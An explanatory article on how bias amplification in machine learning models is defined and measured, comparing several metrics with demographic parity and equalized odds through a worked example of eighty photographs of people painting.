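# Should a fair model match the correlations in its training data?

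## What it means for a model to match, exaggerate or reduce a pattern in its data

Machine learning models learn a task from examples. For instance, a developer building a program to caption photographs collects photographs that already have captions, and a bank that wants to predict which borrowers will repay collects records of past loans. Examples gathered from the world contain its patterns, including ones that link groups of people to outcomes, such as more women than men appearing in pictures of kitchens. A trained model tends to reproduce these patterns.

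The field of algorithmic fairness studies when a model's different treatment of groups is a problem. Such questions predate the field's name. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018), a catalogue of the field's definitions, notes that psychometricians have examined the fairness of educational tests since the 1960s. Much of the field's work consists of fairness metrics, formulas that score how a model treats different groups. Some metrics compare how often each group receives an outcome, and others compare how often the model is wrong about each group. A third kind compares the model's output with its data to measure whether the link between group and outcome is stronger, weaker or the same in the output.

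### A dataset of eighty photographs

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, explain the idea with a dataset small enough to count by hand.

| | Painting | Not painting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Men | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The task is to decide, from the photograph alone, whether the person in it is painting. The model's answer is its prediction. Each photograph also has a label, which is the answer recorded in the data. The ground truth is whether the person really was painting. We assume here that every label matches the ground truth, though in practice the person or institution that recorded a label may have made a mistake.

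Painting is a convenient task because it has a correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry contrasts such tasks, like a phone checking whether a face belongs to its owner, with forecasts. Suppose an algorithm gives a group of prisoners a score that means seven in ten of them will reoffend. If seven in ten do, the score was accurate, even though the other three in ten did not reoffend.

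In the example, gender is the protected attribute, meaning the group characteristic whose link to the output is being examined. Discrimination law lists such characteristics for employment, credit and housing. Mitchell and colleagues observe that elsewhere the choice depends on the history of the groups and the use of the model. In image data, the people pictured seldom supplied the attribute themselves, and Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024) warn in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* that most annotations of such attributes record only what the annotators perceived.

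In the dataset, 75% of the women and 25% of the men are painting. These percentages are the two groups' base rates. The gap of 50 percentage points between them is a simple measure of the base correlation, which is the association between the protected attribute and the outcome in the data chosen for comparison.

### Three models

Suppose three models are trained on these photographs. Like Wang and Russakovsky, we assume that all three classify every man correctly, predicting painting for 10 of the 40, and differ only in their predictions for the women.

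One model predicts painting for 30 of the 40 women, or 75%, which matches the pattern in the data. In the simplest case, which we assume here, it gets every photograph right. A second model exaggerates the pattern by predicting painting for 36 women, or 90%. It finds all 30 painters but adds six women who were doing something else. A third reduces the pattern by predicting painting for only 24 women, or 60%, because it misses six of the painters.

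The gap between women and men is 50 points in the matching model's predictions, 65 in the exaggerating model's and 35 in the reducing model's. Researchers call the exaggeration "bias amplification". The simplest way to measure it is to subtract the gap in the data from the gap in the predictions, which gives 0, +15 and −15 points for the three models. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) applies this measure to the automated scoring of English language learners.

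One would expect ordinary training on such data to exaggerate the pattern. Imagine that some photographs are too blurred to show what the person's hands are doing. A model that answers "painting" for every blurred woman will be right 75% of the time. A model that answers "painting" for a random three-quarters of them, to preserve the proportion, will be right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Training that rewards correct answers therefore favours the model that exaggerates. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on image generators, cites a real case in which the prompt "engineer" produced about 10% women, against 25% in the training data.

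A model can also reverse a pattern, as it would here if it predicted painting for fewer women than men. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compares generative models with real survey data, treats reversal as a separate category alongside amplifying and dampening. In one of its examples, from a US survey of drug use, members of minorities were 3.8 percentage points less likely than the majority to report using marijuana, after adjustment for sex, age, education and income. In a model's output, they were more likely to use it.

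### Demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity

The better-known fairness metrics make no reference to how strong the pattern in the data was. Three of them recur throughout the literature.

Demographic parity holds when each group receives a given prediction at the same rate. Write Ŷ = 1 for a prediction of painting and A for the protected attribute, and the condition is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man).

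The other two depend on error rates. The true positive rate is the share of people with the label "painting" for whom the model predicts painting. The false positive rate is the share of people with the label "not painting" for whom it predicts painting all the same. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds, which holds when both rates are the same for each group. With Y for the label, the condition is

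P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = man), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Equal opportunity is a weaker version of equalized odds that applies only to cases with y = 1, so only the true positive rates must be equal across groups. It suits decisions in which the positive outcome is a benefit. In lending, it requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan whichever group they belong to, but it sets no requirement for those who would default.

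The perfectly accurate model satisfies equalized odds and equal opportunity but fails demographic parity. It identifies every painter and never mistakes a non-painter for one, so its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero for both women and men. A perfect model always has these rates, whatever the base rates. Its prediction rates equal the base rates, so it predicts painting for 75% of women and 25% of men. That 50-point difference is the same as the gap in the data, and a perfect model can satisfy demographic parity only if the base rates are equal.

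A model can satisfy parity on these photographs only by getting some of them wrong. If it predicts painting for half of each group, it must miss at least ten women who are painting and wrongly label at least ten men as painting. That is at least 20 mistakes in 80 photographs, and no other rate shared by both groups gives fewer. Hardt and colleagues consider this a flaw in demographic parity, since a prediction that matches the actual outcome can "hardly be considered discriminatory". They add that parity does not ensure fairness either, because a lender could select applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still accept the same percentage of each.

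One might hope to have parity and equalized odds together by accepting an imperfect model. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show what that would take. Under equalized odds the two groups share one true positive rate, TPR, and one false positive rate, FPR. On the painting data the rates at which the model predicts painting are then

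- for women, 0.75 × TPR + 0.25 × FPR
- for men, 0.25 × TPR + 0.75 × FPR

and the difference between them is 0.5 × (TPR − FPR). Parity requires that difference to be zero, hence TPR = FPR. Such a model predicts painting for painters no more often than for everyone else, and might as well be drawing lots. The same holds for any two groups with unequal base rates.

For men, the accurate, exaggerating and reducing models all have a true positive rate of 100%, a false positive rate of 0% and an accuracy of 100%.

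| Model | Women predicted painting | Gap between women and men | True positive rate, women | False positive rate, women | Accuracy, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | 75% | 50 points | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Exaggerates | 90% | 65 points | 100% | 60% | 85% |
| Reduces | 60% | 35 points | 80% | 0% | 85% |

The exaggerating model passes equal opportunity because it finds every painter, but it fails equalized odds. The reducing model fails both, although it comes closest of the three to demographic parity. Wang and Russakovsky argue for a metric that starts from the correlation in the data because the difference in false positive rates detects only the exaggeration, the difference in true positive rates detects only the reduction, and the difference in accuracy detects both but gives them the same score.

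Demographic parity uses only the predictions and group membership, so it can be used where there is no reliable ground truth, as Bargh and colleagues point out. Equalized odds and equal opportunity also require labels, so they are only as reliable as those labels.

### The baseline and the target

Exaggeration is measured against a baseline set of rates, which in the painting data are 75% and 25%. The target is the set of rates that a model ought to produce. With the photographs, the baseline and the target are the same only because each photograph has a correct answer, the labels record it, and the model's job is to report it. If any of these conditions fails, exaggeration can still be measured from the baseline, but the target has to come from somewhere else.

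*Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a "reference", which records what a population looks like, from a "target", which is a standard for what a model's outputs ought to look like. The researchers asked six language models to invent a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each, and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women are 33% of US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, and an equal split would be 50%. The models' output is far from all three possible baselines, but neither the output nor the statistics can determine which one, if any, the models should have matched. The paper argues that choosing 33% implicitly makes fidelity to the present labour market the goal.

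Smith and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey, reserving "bias" for a measured disparity and "fairness" for a declared ideal, and complain that researchers sometimes confuse the two. The distinction can also be tested in a model's behaviour. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) gave six language models pairs of equally qualified candidates who differed only in demographic characteristics, and asked who was likely to be picked and who should be. For one technician's job, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the white candidate would be picked, citing documented discrimination, but chose the other candidate when asked who should be. GPT-5.5 treated the candidates as equal both times. An accurate answer to the first question describes a pattern, which a model would act on if it gave the same answer to the second.

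Bias amplification metrics make it easy to confuse the baseline with the target, because their best score, zero, means that the model agrees with its data. Dehdashtian and colleagues point out that reducing amplification therefore removes bias only down to the level already in the training set. A developer who tunes a model until the metric reads zero has adopted the data's rates as the target, whether or not anyone chose that target deliberately. Someone might choose it deliberately, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view of this kind, Eva's "base rate tracking" (2022), on which fairness requires a group's average risk score to mirror its actual base rate. The alternative is to make the model produce different rates on purpose. Because the metric takes the data's correlations as its zero point, it can't be used to decide when a model should match them and when it should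 depart from them.

The data may be the wrong target in three situations. First, some tasks have no correct answer. Many words would fit the gap in Wang and Russakovsky's example, "The ___ went on a walk", and no label could record the right one. Second, a correct answer may exist, but the labels are wrong more often for one group than for another, or they record something other than the quality the decision is about. Mitchell and colleagues class such measurement errors as statistical bias, a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it currently is. In the third situation, which they call societal bias, the data may be accurate but still record objectionable social structures, so the difference between the groups is real but its causes are unjust.

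## How bias amplification is measured

Subtracting the gap in the data from the gap in the predictions is enough when there is one activity and two groups. Real image collections have dozens or hundreds of activities and objects, some have more than two groups, and many models predict a person's gender as well as their activity. Researchers have proposed several metrics for these cases, which can give opposite results on whether the same model exaggerates or reduces a pattern.

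### The 2017 metric

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, proposed the first metric for bias amplification. They trained models on two collections of web photographs to predict a person's gender together with the activity or objects in the picture. The labels in imSitu give an activity and the people and things involved in it. The labels in COCO list objects, so the researchers took the person's gender from the captions. Women were the cooks in 67% of imSitu's training images of cooking, but the trained model predicted that the cook was a woman in 84% of the images it labelled as cooking.

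The metric starts from a bias score for each pair of an outcome o and a group g:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

Here c(o, g) is the number of images that contain both, and the denominator adds up the same count for every group. For cooking and women, the bias score is the share of cooking pictures that show a woman. Write b\* for the score in the training labels and b̃ for the score in the model's predictions on new images. The amplification is the average increase:

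(1/|O|) × Σ [b̃(o, g) − b\*(o, g)], summed over pairs with b\*(o, g) > 1/|G|

|O| is the number of outcomes and |G| the number of groups. With two groups, the condition picks out whichever gender appears in more than half of an outcome's pictures.

In the painting data, 30 of the 40 painters are women, so b\* is 0.75. The exaggerating model predicts painting for 36 women and 10 men. If it gets everyone's gender right, b̃ is 36/46, or about 0.783, and the amplification is about 0.033. For the reducing model, b̃ is 24/34, or about 0.706, and the amplification is about −0.044. Each model makes six mistakes about women, but the scores differ in size because the mistakes change the total number of predicted painters as well as the number of women among them.

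On COCO's test images, Zhao and colleagues measured an average amplification of 0.040. They then tried to remove it by adjusting all the test predictions together, so that the gender ratio for each object stayed within 0.05 of its ratio in the training set. This cut the amplification to 0.021 and barely changed the model's precision, from 45.40% to 45.38%.

### Ovens, keyboards and a change of threshold

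Wang and Russakovsky raise three objections to this metric. One is that the sum leaves out any group that makes up less than 1/|G| of the people with an outcome. Suppose that 40 of 50 people in one group have some outcome, 10 of 50 in another, and 20 of 30 in a third. A model gets the first group right but predicts the outcome for nobody in the second group and everybody in the third, which makes both of those patterns more extreme. Its 2017 score is still zero, because only the first group makes up more than a third of the people with the outcome, and its share remains 40 out of 70.

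Another objection is that the 2017 metric can mistake an increase in bias for a reduction when groups differ in size. In COCO, men appear in about 71% of all the pictures but only 56% of those with ovens, so ovens turn up with men less often than chance would predict. The metric still treats ovens as linked to men, because men appear in more than half of the oven pictures. The trained model lowered men's share of the oven pictures by 10 percentage points, which exaggerated the real link between ovens and women. The metric recorded this as −0.10, a reduction in bias.

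Finally, the 2017 score conveniently needs no labels for the test images, but without them it can't separate errors in predicting the object from errors in predicting gender. For example, men's share of the keyboard pictures rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. Wang and Russakovsky checked the predictions against the labels and found that the fault was mostly in how the model predicted gender. Among pictures that contained a keyboard, it labelled 78% of the people as men, when 70% were. It underpredicted keyboards in pictures of men, predicting them for 0.20% of those pictures when 0.32% contained one.

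Across the dataset as a whole, too, the model predicted "man" for 75.6% of the pictures, although only 71.2% showed one. Wang and Russakovsky changed the threshold, the level of confidence at which the model answers "man", until the two percentages agreed. That alone reduced the amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, while the 2017 paper's own correction reduced it only to 0.021. Most of COCO's objects appear mainly with men, so a model that predicts "man" slightly too often gets a higher amplification score on many of them without having learned anything about the individual objects.

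### The directional metric

Wang and Russakovsky replace the 2017 score with two scores, one for each direction in which the errors can run. Write A for group membership, T for the task (such as painting), and a hat for a prediction. Both scores have the form

BiasAmp = 1/(|A||T|) × Σ [y Δ + (1 − y)(−Δ)]

where the sum covers every pair of a group a and a task t, and |A| and |T| are the numbers of groups and tasks.

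- y is 1 if P(A = a, T = t) > P(A = a) × P(T = t), and 0 otherwise. It records whether the group and the task occur together more often than chance would predict. This takes the size of the groups into account, so ovens count as linked to women.
- Δ is the change from the data to the predictions. When y is 0, the formula reverses the sign of Δ, so that making a rare combination even rarer also counts as exaggeration.

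The two directions differ only in Δ:

- group to task (A→T): Δ = P(T̂ = t | A = a) − P(T = t | A = a)
- task to group (T→A): Δ = P(Â = a | T = t) − P(A = a | T = t)

The group-to-task score compares how often the model predicts painting for women with how often women are actually painting. In the exaggerating model, Δ is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 for women and 0 for men, which averages to 0.075 over the two groups. With two groups and one task, the score is always half the difference that simple subtraction gives, which here is 15 points. The reducing model scores −0.075, so six mistakes now change the score by the same amount in either direction.

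In an example of task-to-group amplification, a different model recognises painting perfectly but predicts gender partly from the easel. It labels 36 of the 40 painters as women, when only 30 are, and makes no mistakes about the people who are not painting. Women's share of the painters rises from 0.75 to 0.90. Men's share falls from 0.25 to 0.10, which also counts as +0.15 because men are less likely than chance to be painting. The task-to-group score is therefore 0.15, and the group-to-task score is zero. Six mistakes produce twice the score here because labelling a man as a woman changes both groups' shares.

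Wang and Russakovsky covered up the people in COCO's photographs and trained models on the altered pictures to test whether the two scores separate the two kinds of error.

| Metric | Original pictures | Noisy mask over the person | Full mask over the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 metric | 0.0101 | 0.0141 | 0.0193 |
| Group to task | 0.0009 | −0.0042 | −0.0051 |
| Task to group | 0.0267 | 0.0425 | 0.0491 |

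When the person is hidden, gender can influence the model's object predictions less, so the group-to-task score falls. The model must also rely more on the objects to guess gender, so the task-to-group score rises. Someone using only the 2017 metric would conclude that hiding the person made the bias worse, without knowing why. The differences between the two kinds of mask are too small to rely on.

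The distinction matters in practice because the remedies are different. A developer can remove task-to-group amplification completely by not predicting gender at all, and Wang and Russakovsky see few good reasons to predict it. An image captioner could write "person" instead of "man" or "woman". They describe Equalizer, a captioning model designed to get gendered words right. It did so in some pictures, but it also invented stereotyped details. Where an older model had described a man at a market selling bananas, Equalizer correctly wrote "woman" but described her as wearing a red dress and holding an umbrella.

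Both scores also vary between training runs. Wang and Russakovsky trained three kinds of image model five times each on photographs of celebrities. The models ranked consistently by precision, but the ranges of their amplification scores overlapped too much to tell which were fairer. Of 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed, 25 reported a fairness metric without error bars.

### Why models exaggerate

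In the blurred photographs, a model gained accuracy by answering "painting" for every woman whose hands it could not make out. This works only if the blur hides the activity but not the woman's gender. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) tested whether this difference in visibility causes bias amplification in general in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*.

One study divided small pictures of clothes, animals and other objects into two arbitrary classes, then inverted some of the images to create two artificial groups. It controlled the correlation between group and class by varying the share of images inverted in each class, for example 20% in one and 80% in the other. Whether an image is inverted is very easy to recognise, while its class is harder. When the groups were evenly spread across the classes, there was no correlation to exaggerate, and when group and class matched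 perfectly, the correlation could not get any stronger. At the levels in between, the models consistently exaggerated it.

The exaggeration was greatest early in training, when the models relied on inversion because it was the quickest way to reduce their errors. It shrank as they learned to recognise the objects. Hall and colleagues then swapped the roles, so that the models predicted inversion and the objects defined the groups. This time the models reduced the pattern early in training. In another experiment, the researchers overlaid two pictures, one showing the class and the other the group, and varied how visible each was. The models reduced the pattern when the group picture was faint and exaggerated it when the group picture was clearly more visible than the class picture.

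These results come from artificial groups and two-way choices, but ordinary photographs provide similar evidence. *Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2022; a different Zhao) found that in COCO, group-to-task amplification rises with the size of the person in the picture, which makes gender easier to recognise. The correlation was 0.89.

Hall and colleagues also found that exaggeration was lowest for models of intermediate capacity. They suspect that small models depend on whatever is easiest to recognise, while large ones can learn the group as well as the class and use it to become more confident. Very small training sets produced less exaggeration than medium-sized ones, probably because the models never learned the pattern. Developers can reduce exaggeration by tuning such settings, but this sometimes lowers accuracy. The amount of regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model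 simple) that minimised exaggeration was more than twice the amount that maximised accuracy.

*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) examines a related problem that doesn't involve a protected attribute, in which a model predicts one class too often. Its theory implies that some of this bias is unavoidable. The rest comes from gradient descent, the standard method of training a model through many small adjustments, which gives too much weight to weakly informative features. Removing those features reduced the bias without harming accuracy. If the same holds for groups, bias amplification is partly a rational way to predict under uncertainty and partly a defect that better training would fix.

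A shortage of examples can have the same effect. In the exam data of *BRIDGE the Gap*, English learners with top marks wrote less than 1% of the answers, so they had very little influence on what the scoring model learned. The model widened the gap in top marks by 3.4% to 9.0% of its original size. The paper shows that such a widening must come from two kinds of mistake: giving undeserved top marks to other students more often than to English learners, and withholding deserved ones more often from English learners.

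### Combinations of attributes and unlabelled objects

A dataset can be balanced for each individual label and still contain strong patterns in combinations of labels. In imSitu, pictures of unloading and pictures taken indoors both show mostly men, but pictures of people unloading things indoors show mostly women. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang explain that the men are typically unloading packages outside, while the women are unloading laundry or dishes inside. A metric that considers one label at a time doesn't detect this reversal.

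Their multi-attribute metric therefore calculates the change for every combination of labels that occurs with the groups. They tested it on images of handwritten digits, to which they added white pixels in three corners. Each pixel on its own was equally common in both groups, but certain pairs were not, and 80% of the images with one such pair belonged to the same group. In the trained model's predictions, that share rose to 92%, but the single-label metrics all measured zero amplification.

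The multi-attribute metric uses the absolute value of each change, so a decrease counts the same as an increase. It also reports the variance of the changes, which shows whether amplification is spread evenly or concentrated in a few combinations.

Even this depends on complete labels. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, give the example of cooking pictures split equally between women and men, in which the women wear hairnets and the men mostly do not. If nobody has labelled the hairnets, the dataset appears balanced, but a model can still use them to link cooking with women.

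Their solution is to measure predictability. They train a second, simpler model to guess the task from the person's group, once using the true labels and once using the first model's predictions. If the predictions are easier to guess than the labels, the first model has strengthened the link. With Ψ for how well the guesser does, the score is

(Ψ for predictions − Ψ for labels) / (Ψ for predictions + Ψ for labels)

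and it always lies between −1 and 1. In the painting data, the best guess is "painting" for every woman and "not painting" for every man. This is right for 82.5% of the exaggerating model's predictions. The model itself makes mistakes in 6 of the 80 pictures, or 7.5%, so for a fair comparison Tokas and colleagues would first flip a random 7.5% of the labels. The guess is then right for about 71% of the labels, and the score is about 0.07. For the other direction, the guesser predicts the group from the task.

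They tried this on 6,156 COCO pictures in which every labelled object appeared equally often with men and women. As they covered up more of each person, the model relied more on the background to predict gender, including skis and ski poles that were not among the labelled objects. The predictability score rose from 0.02 to 0.10, while the 2017 and directional scores stayed at zero.

The predictability metric defines an unbiased dataset differently from the directional metric. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and an employer hires 50 of the men and 25 of the women. This dataset is unbiased under the directional metric because the employer hired a quarter of each group, but biased under the predictability metric because the four combinations of gender and hiring outcome are not equally common. Tokas and colleagues recommend the directional metric for cases like this.

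### What a good score rewards

Most of these metrics are signed, giving positive numbers for exaggeration and negative numbers for reduction. Others, like the multi-attribute metric, are absolute. Which model scores best depends on this choice. The table compares the three models of the painting data with a fourth, which predicts painting too often for both groups. The last column applies the absolute value to the directional score.

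| Model | Women predicted painting | Men predicted painting | 2017 metric | Directional, signed | Directional, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | 75% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exaggerates | 90% | 25% | +0.033 | +0.075 | 0.075 |
| Reduces | 60% | 25% | −0.044 | −0.075 | 0.075 |
| Overpredicts for everyone | 90% | 40% | −0.058 | 0 | 0.15 |

The fourth model has a perfect signed score, although it raises each group's rate by 15 percentage points. This increase strengthens the pattern for women and weakens it for men, so the two changes cancel. A signed score of zero therefore means only that the gap between the groups is unchanged on average.

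Cancellation gets worse when one average covers many tasks. If a model exaggerates the link between women and cooking and reduces the link between men and driving by the same amount, its average is zero. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang found a model with changes of +0.61 and −0.60 on two labels and an overall 2017 score of about zero. On a version of imSitu they had balanced for single labels, the signed task-to-group score was 0.7 and the absolute score was 11.9, both multiplied by 100. Wang and Russakovsky suggested reporting each pair separately to avoid cancellation, but this makes models hard to compare when there are hundreds of pairs. The predictability score has the same weakness, since it combines all groups and tasks into one number.

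A signed score also doesn't define the best result. Researchers sometimes treat lower as better. *BRIDGE the Gap* reports how far each scoring model widens the gap in average marks between English learners and other students. For one exam question, it ranks a result of −0.0037 ahead of −0.0006, which is much closer to the human markers' gap, though the difference between the two results is far smaller than the variation between training runs. Taken literally, "lower is better" would rank a model that predicts painting for every man and no woman above one that predicts painting for half of each group. The first model has the lowest possible directional score, −0.75, while the second satisfies demographic parity and scores −0.25.

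An absolute score avoids that result because its best possible value is zero. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang consider this an advantage, since the ideal is unambiguous and a large reduction can also do harm. Women are 52% of the people typing in imSitu, and a model that rarely predicted typing for women could also reinforce a stereotype. However, an absolute score penalises every deliberate attempt to weaken a pattern. The parity model scores 0.25, which is worse than any model in the table. Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, accept this implication, writing that a well-debiased model's output will "closely mirror the training distributions".

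Experiments by Dwivedi and colleagues show a problem with measuring bias amplification against the training data. They trained models on coloured digits whose colours almost always indicated the digit, then tested them on digits with different proportions of colours. Ordinary training reached 25.5% accuracy, and their debiasing method reached 74.6%. Yet the debiasing method scored worse on the multi-attribute metric, 26.7 against 14.5 (lower is better), because its predictions no longer resembled the training data. Dwivedi and colleagues therefore propose using the correct labels of the test images as the baseline, which gives their method a score of 0.32 and ordinary training 1.07.

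This repair relies on correct labels. Wang and Russakovsky likewise recommend their metric for tasks with a known answer, such as detecting automated accounts on social media, and advise against relying on it for completing sentences or predicting crime. Even with correct labels, a model that scores zero leaves the gap between the groups in place. Hall and colleagues point out that narrowing this gap may mean refusing a benefit to some qualified members of the advantaged group while giving it to similarly qualified members of the other group.

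## The case for rewarding a match, and what a match can hide

A perfectly accurate model of the painting photographs leaves a gap of 50 percentage points between women and men, and still gets the best possible amplification score, zero. Researchers who use these metrics consider that the right result. Their case has four premises, most of which Wang and Russakovsky state openly:

1. Every photograph has a correct answer, and its label records that answer.
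2. A model that gives only correct answers treats nobody unfairly, even if its answers differ between groups.
3. Mistakes that follow an existing stereotype do more harm than mistakes that go against it.
4. The correlations in the data show which mistakes follow a stereotype.

If all four are true, exaggerated correlations are the fault to look for, because a model can strengthen a correlation only by making mistakes, and those mistakes are the harmful ones.

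The premise about labels holds for photographs of people painting, but it fails for data whose labels are wrong more often for one group. The premise about accuracy separates this approach from demographic parity, which the perfect model fails. That model describes everyone correctly, so nobody can complain about their own caption. This argument is most convincing when the output is only a description. When the output determines who gets something, people may object to a decision even if the prediction behind it is accurate. Wang and Russakovsky think other metrics are better for judging whether a system allocates resources fairly.

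For the premise about harm, they give the example of a model that wrongly labels people as cooking. They argue that the mistake has a worse connotation when the person is a woman, because errors that continue a history of systemic bias can do more damage than errors that don't. They add that patterns in the training data can often help identify the more damaging errors.

The approach has practical merits too. The score subtracts the pattern in the data from the pattern in the output, so it isolates what the model has added, and its sign shows whether the model over-predicts or under-predicts. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang also point out that amplification metrics, unlike parity, don't imply an ideal distribution. People who disagree about how many women should appear in pictures of kitchens can still agree that a captioning program should not report more women than the pictures show.

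### Do mistakes that follow a stereotype do more harm?

Angelina Wang and other colleagues later tested the premises about harm and stereotypes in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024). They asked 80 people in the United States which of the 80 kinds of object in the COCO photographs Americans associate with men or with women. Only 13 objects were reported as stereotyped by more than half of the people asked. These included handbags and wine glasses for women, and ties and trucks for men. Nobody reported a stereotype for 18 objects, including keyboards, which the 2017 amplification paper had singled out as an example of growing bias towards men. An average over all of COCO's objects therefore consists largely of correlations that few people recognise as stereotypes.

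The researchers then showed 600 people an invented page of photo search results that contained mistakes. Some saw pictures of women wrongly returned for "oven", some saw pictures of men with the same mistake, and others saw neutral mistakes, such as bowls wrongly detected in pictures of women. Afterwards they answered questions about their beliefs and attitudes, and wrote tags and captions for other images. The kind of mistake they had seen made no statistically significant difference to their scores on any of these measures.

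Whether a mistake followed a stereotype did affect how harmful women found it. In another experiment, 100 participants rated how personally harmful they found various mistakes, from 0 to 9. Women rated mistakes that followed a stereotype 1.06 points higher than neutral ones and 0.73 points higher than mistakes that went against a stereotype. Men's ratings showed no clear difference in either comparison.

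A third experiment, with 300 participants and a wider range of objects, complicated this result. Women again rated mistakes that followed a stereotype as more harmful, by 0.25 points, but men rated mistakes that went against one as more harmful, by 0.34 points. Men objected most to mistakes about things people wear, such as lipstick wrongly detected on a man. Wang and colleagues suggest that anxiety about masculinity or hostility towards transgender people may explain this reaction. If so, they argue, designers should give it less weight. That may well be right, but it means that designers cannot choose which mistakes a metric should penalise from reports of harm alone, because someone must also decide which reports to act on.

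These experiments only partly support the premise about harm. The effect is modest and appears in women's reported experience, but a single exposure did not measurably change beliefs. Wang and colleagues suspect that effects on belief are too gradual for a short survey to detect. In *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, the philosopher Bolinger explains how individually trivial mistakes could still add up to a serious wrong. When many people draw the same conclusion from a visible trait such as race or sex, members of the group face the same mistake in many settings throughout their lives, which narrows what they can do. Bolinger compares each contributor to a torturer in a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Each of a thousand torturers presses a button that makes no victim's pain perceptibly worse, but together they cause severe pain.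 A mistake that nobody else makes does not accumulate in this way.

The premise that correlations reveal stereotypes is weaker, because people associate few of COCO's objects with either gender. A developer could address this weakness by measuring only the object-gender pairs that people recognise as stereotypes, but would then have to decide how much agreement to require. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that counting an object only when more than half of respondents agree favours the majority's opinion.

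### Two classifiers that see only gender

According to the argument for matching, a perfectly accurate model is fair, and it always scores zero. But a model that scores zero is not necessarily fair, as two crude classifiers show. Both predict whether the person in a photograph is painting from a single input, which is whether that person is a woman or a man.

The proportional classifier predicts painting for a random 75% of women and 25% of men, matching the rates in the data. The majority classifier predicts the more common answer for each group, so it predicts painting for all of the women and none of the men.

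| Classifier | Women predicted painting | Men predicted painting | Group-to-task amplification | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 75% | 25% | 0 | 80 of 80 (100%) |
| Proportional | 75% | 25% | 0 | 50 of 80 on average (62.5%) |
| Majority | 100% | 0% | +0.25 | 60 of 80 (75%) |

The proportional classifier only stereotypes, because it has no information about a person except gender. It gives a woman at an easel and a woman reading a newspaper the same 75% chance of being labeled "painting". Yet it gets the same amplification score as the perfect model. The 2017 metric also gives it zero, since women make up 30 of its 40 predicted painters, as they do in the data. The predictability metric of Tokas and colleagues is an exception. It gives a score of about 0.14 because it adjusts the labels for the classifier's error rate.

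An equalized odds check easily reveals the problem. The proportional classifier finds 75% of the women who are painting but only 25% of the men who are. Among people who are not painting, it wrongly predicts painting for 75% of the women and 25% of the men. The true positive and false positive rates therefore each differ by 50 percentage points between women and men.

The majority classifier scores worse on amplification although it is right more often. This is no accident of the two examples. Take any classifier that sees only gender and predicts painting for a share p of women and 1 − p of men. On these photographs:

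- accuracy = 0.25 + 0.5p
- amplification = p − 0.75

Accuracy and amplification rise together, so a developer who can change only p must choose between higher accuracy and lower amplification. Tossing a coin for everyone (p = 0.5) gives an accuracy of 50% and an amplification score of −0.25, and accuracy rises by five percentage points for each 0.1 increase in that score.

The more accurate classifier is not obviously the fairer one. Twenty people in the photographs go against the pattern: ten women who are not painting and ten men who are. The majority classifier is wrong about all twenty and right about the other sixty. The proportional classifier is right, on average, about five of the twenty and 45 of the sixty. It makes ten more mistakes in total, but someone might reasonably prefer it because it gives unusual people some chance of a correct answer. Still, when it is right about a woman,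 it is right by chance, because it guesses at random using no information about her except her gender.

Real models use much more than gender, but they may fall back on it for blurred photographs. Suppose that half of the photographs are blurred and that the model is right about all the clear ones. If it always gives the more common answer for the person's gender on the blurred half, its overall accuracy is 87.5% and its amplification is 0.125. If it instead guesses each answer in proportion to how common it is for that gender, its overall accuracy is 81.25% and its amplification is zero, even though it still judges half of the people by their gender alone.

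### Why mistakes cancel

*BRIDGE the Gap*, the 2026 paper on automated scoring of science tests, contains a derivation that explains how so many mistakes can produce a score of zero. For each group, write TP for the share of people whom the model correctly predicts to have the outcome, FP for the share to whom it wrongly gives the outcome, and FN for the share to whom it wrongly denies it. All three are shares of the whole group, unlike the true and false positive rates. Then

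- the rate in the predictions is TP + FP
- the rate in the labels is TP + FN

and the difference between them is FP − FN. Amplification compares this difference across the groups:

amplification = (FP − FN for women) − (FP − FN for men)

For the proportional classifier, FP and FN are both 18.75% for women and for men. FP − FN is therefore zero for each group, although the classifier is wrong about 37.5% of each. For the majority classifier, FP is 25% and FN is zero for women, and the reverse is true for men. The difference between the groups is 0.25 − (−0.25) = 0.5, which the directional metric halves to 0.25.

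Amplification thus depends on the difference between the two kinds of mistake, while a model's overall error rate is their sum, FP + FN. A model with no mistakes has no amplification, but one with many mistakes can also have none if the two kinds are equally common. Accuracy therefore guarantees a match only when it is perfect. Otherwise, a change to the model can improve both, as removing the exaggerating model's six mistakes does, or improve one and worsen the other. Wang and Russakovsky note in passing that amplification and accuracy do not always move together.

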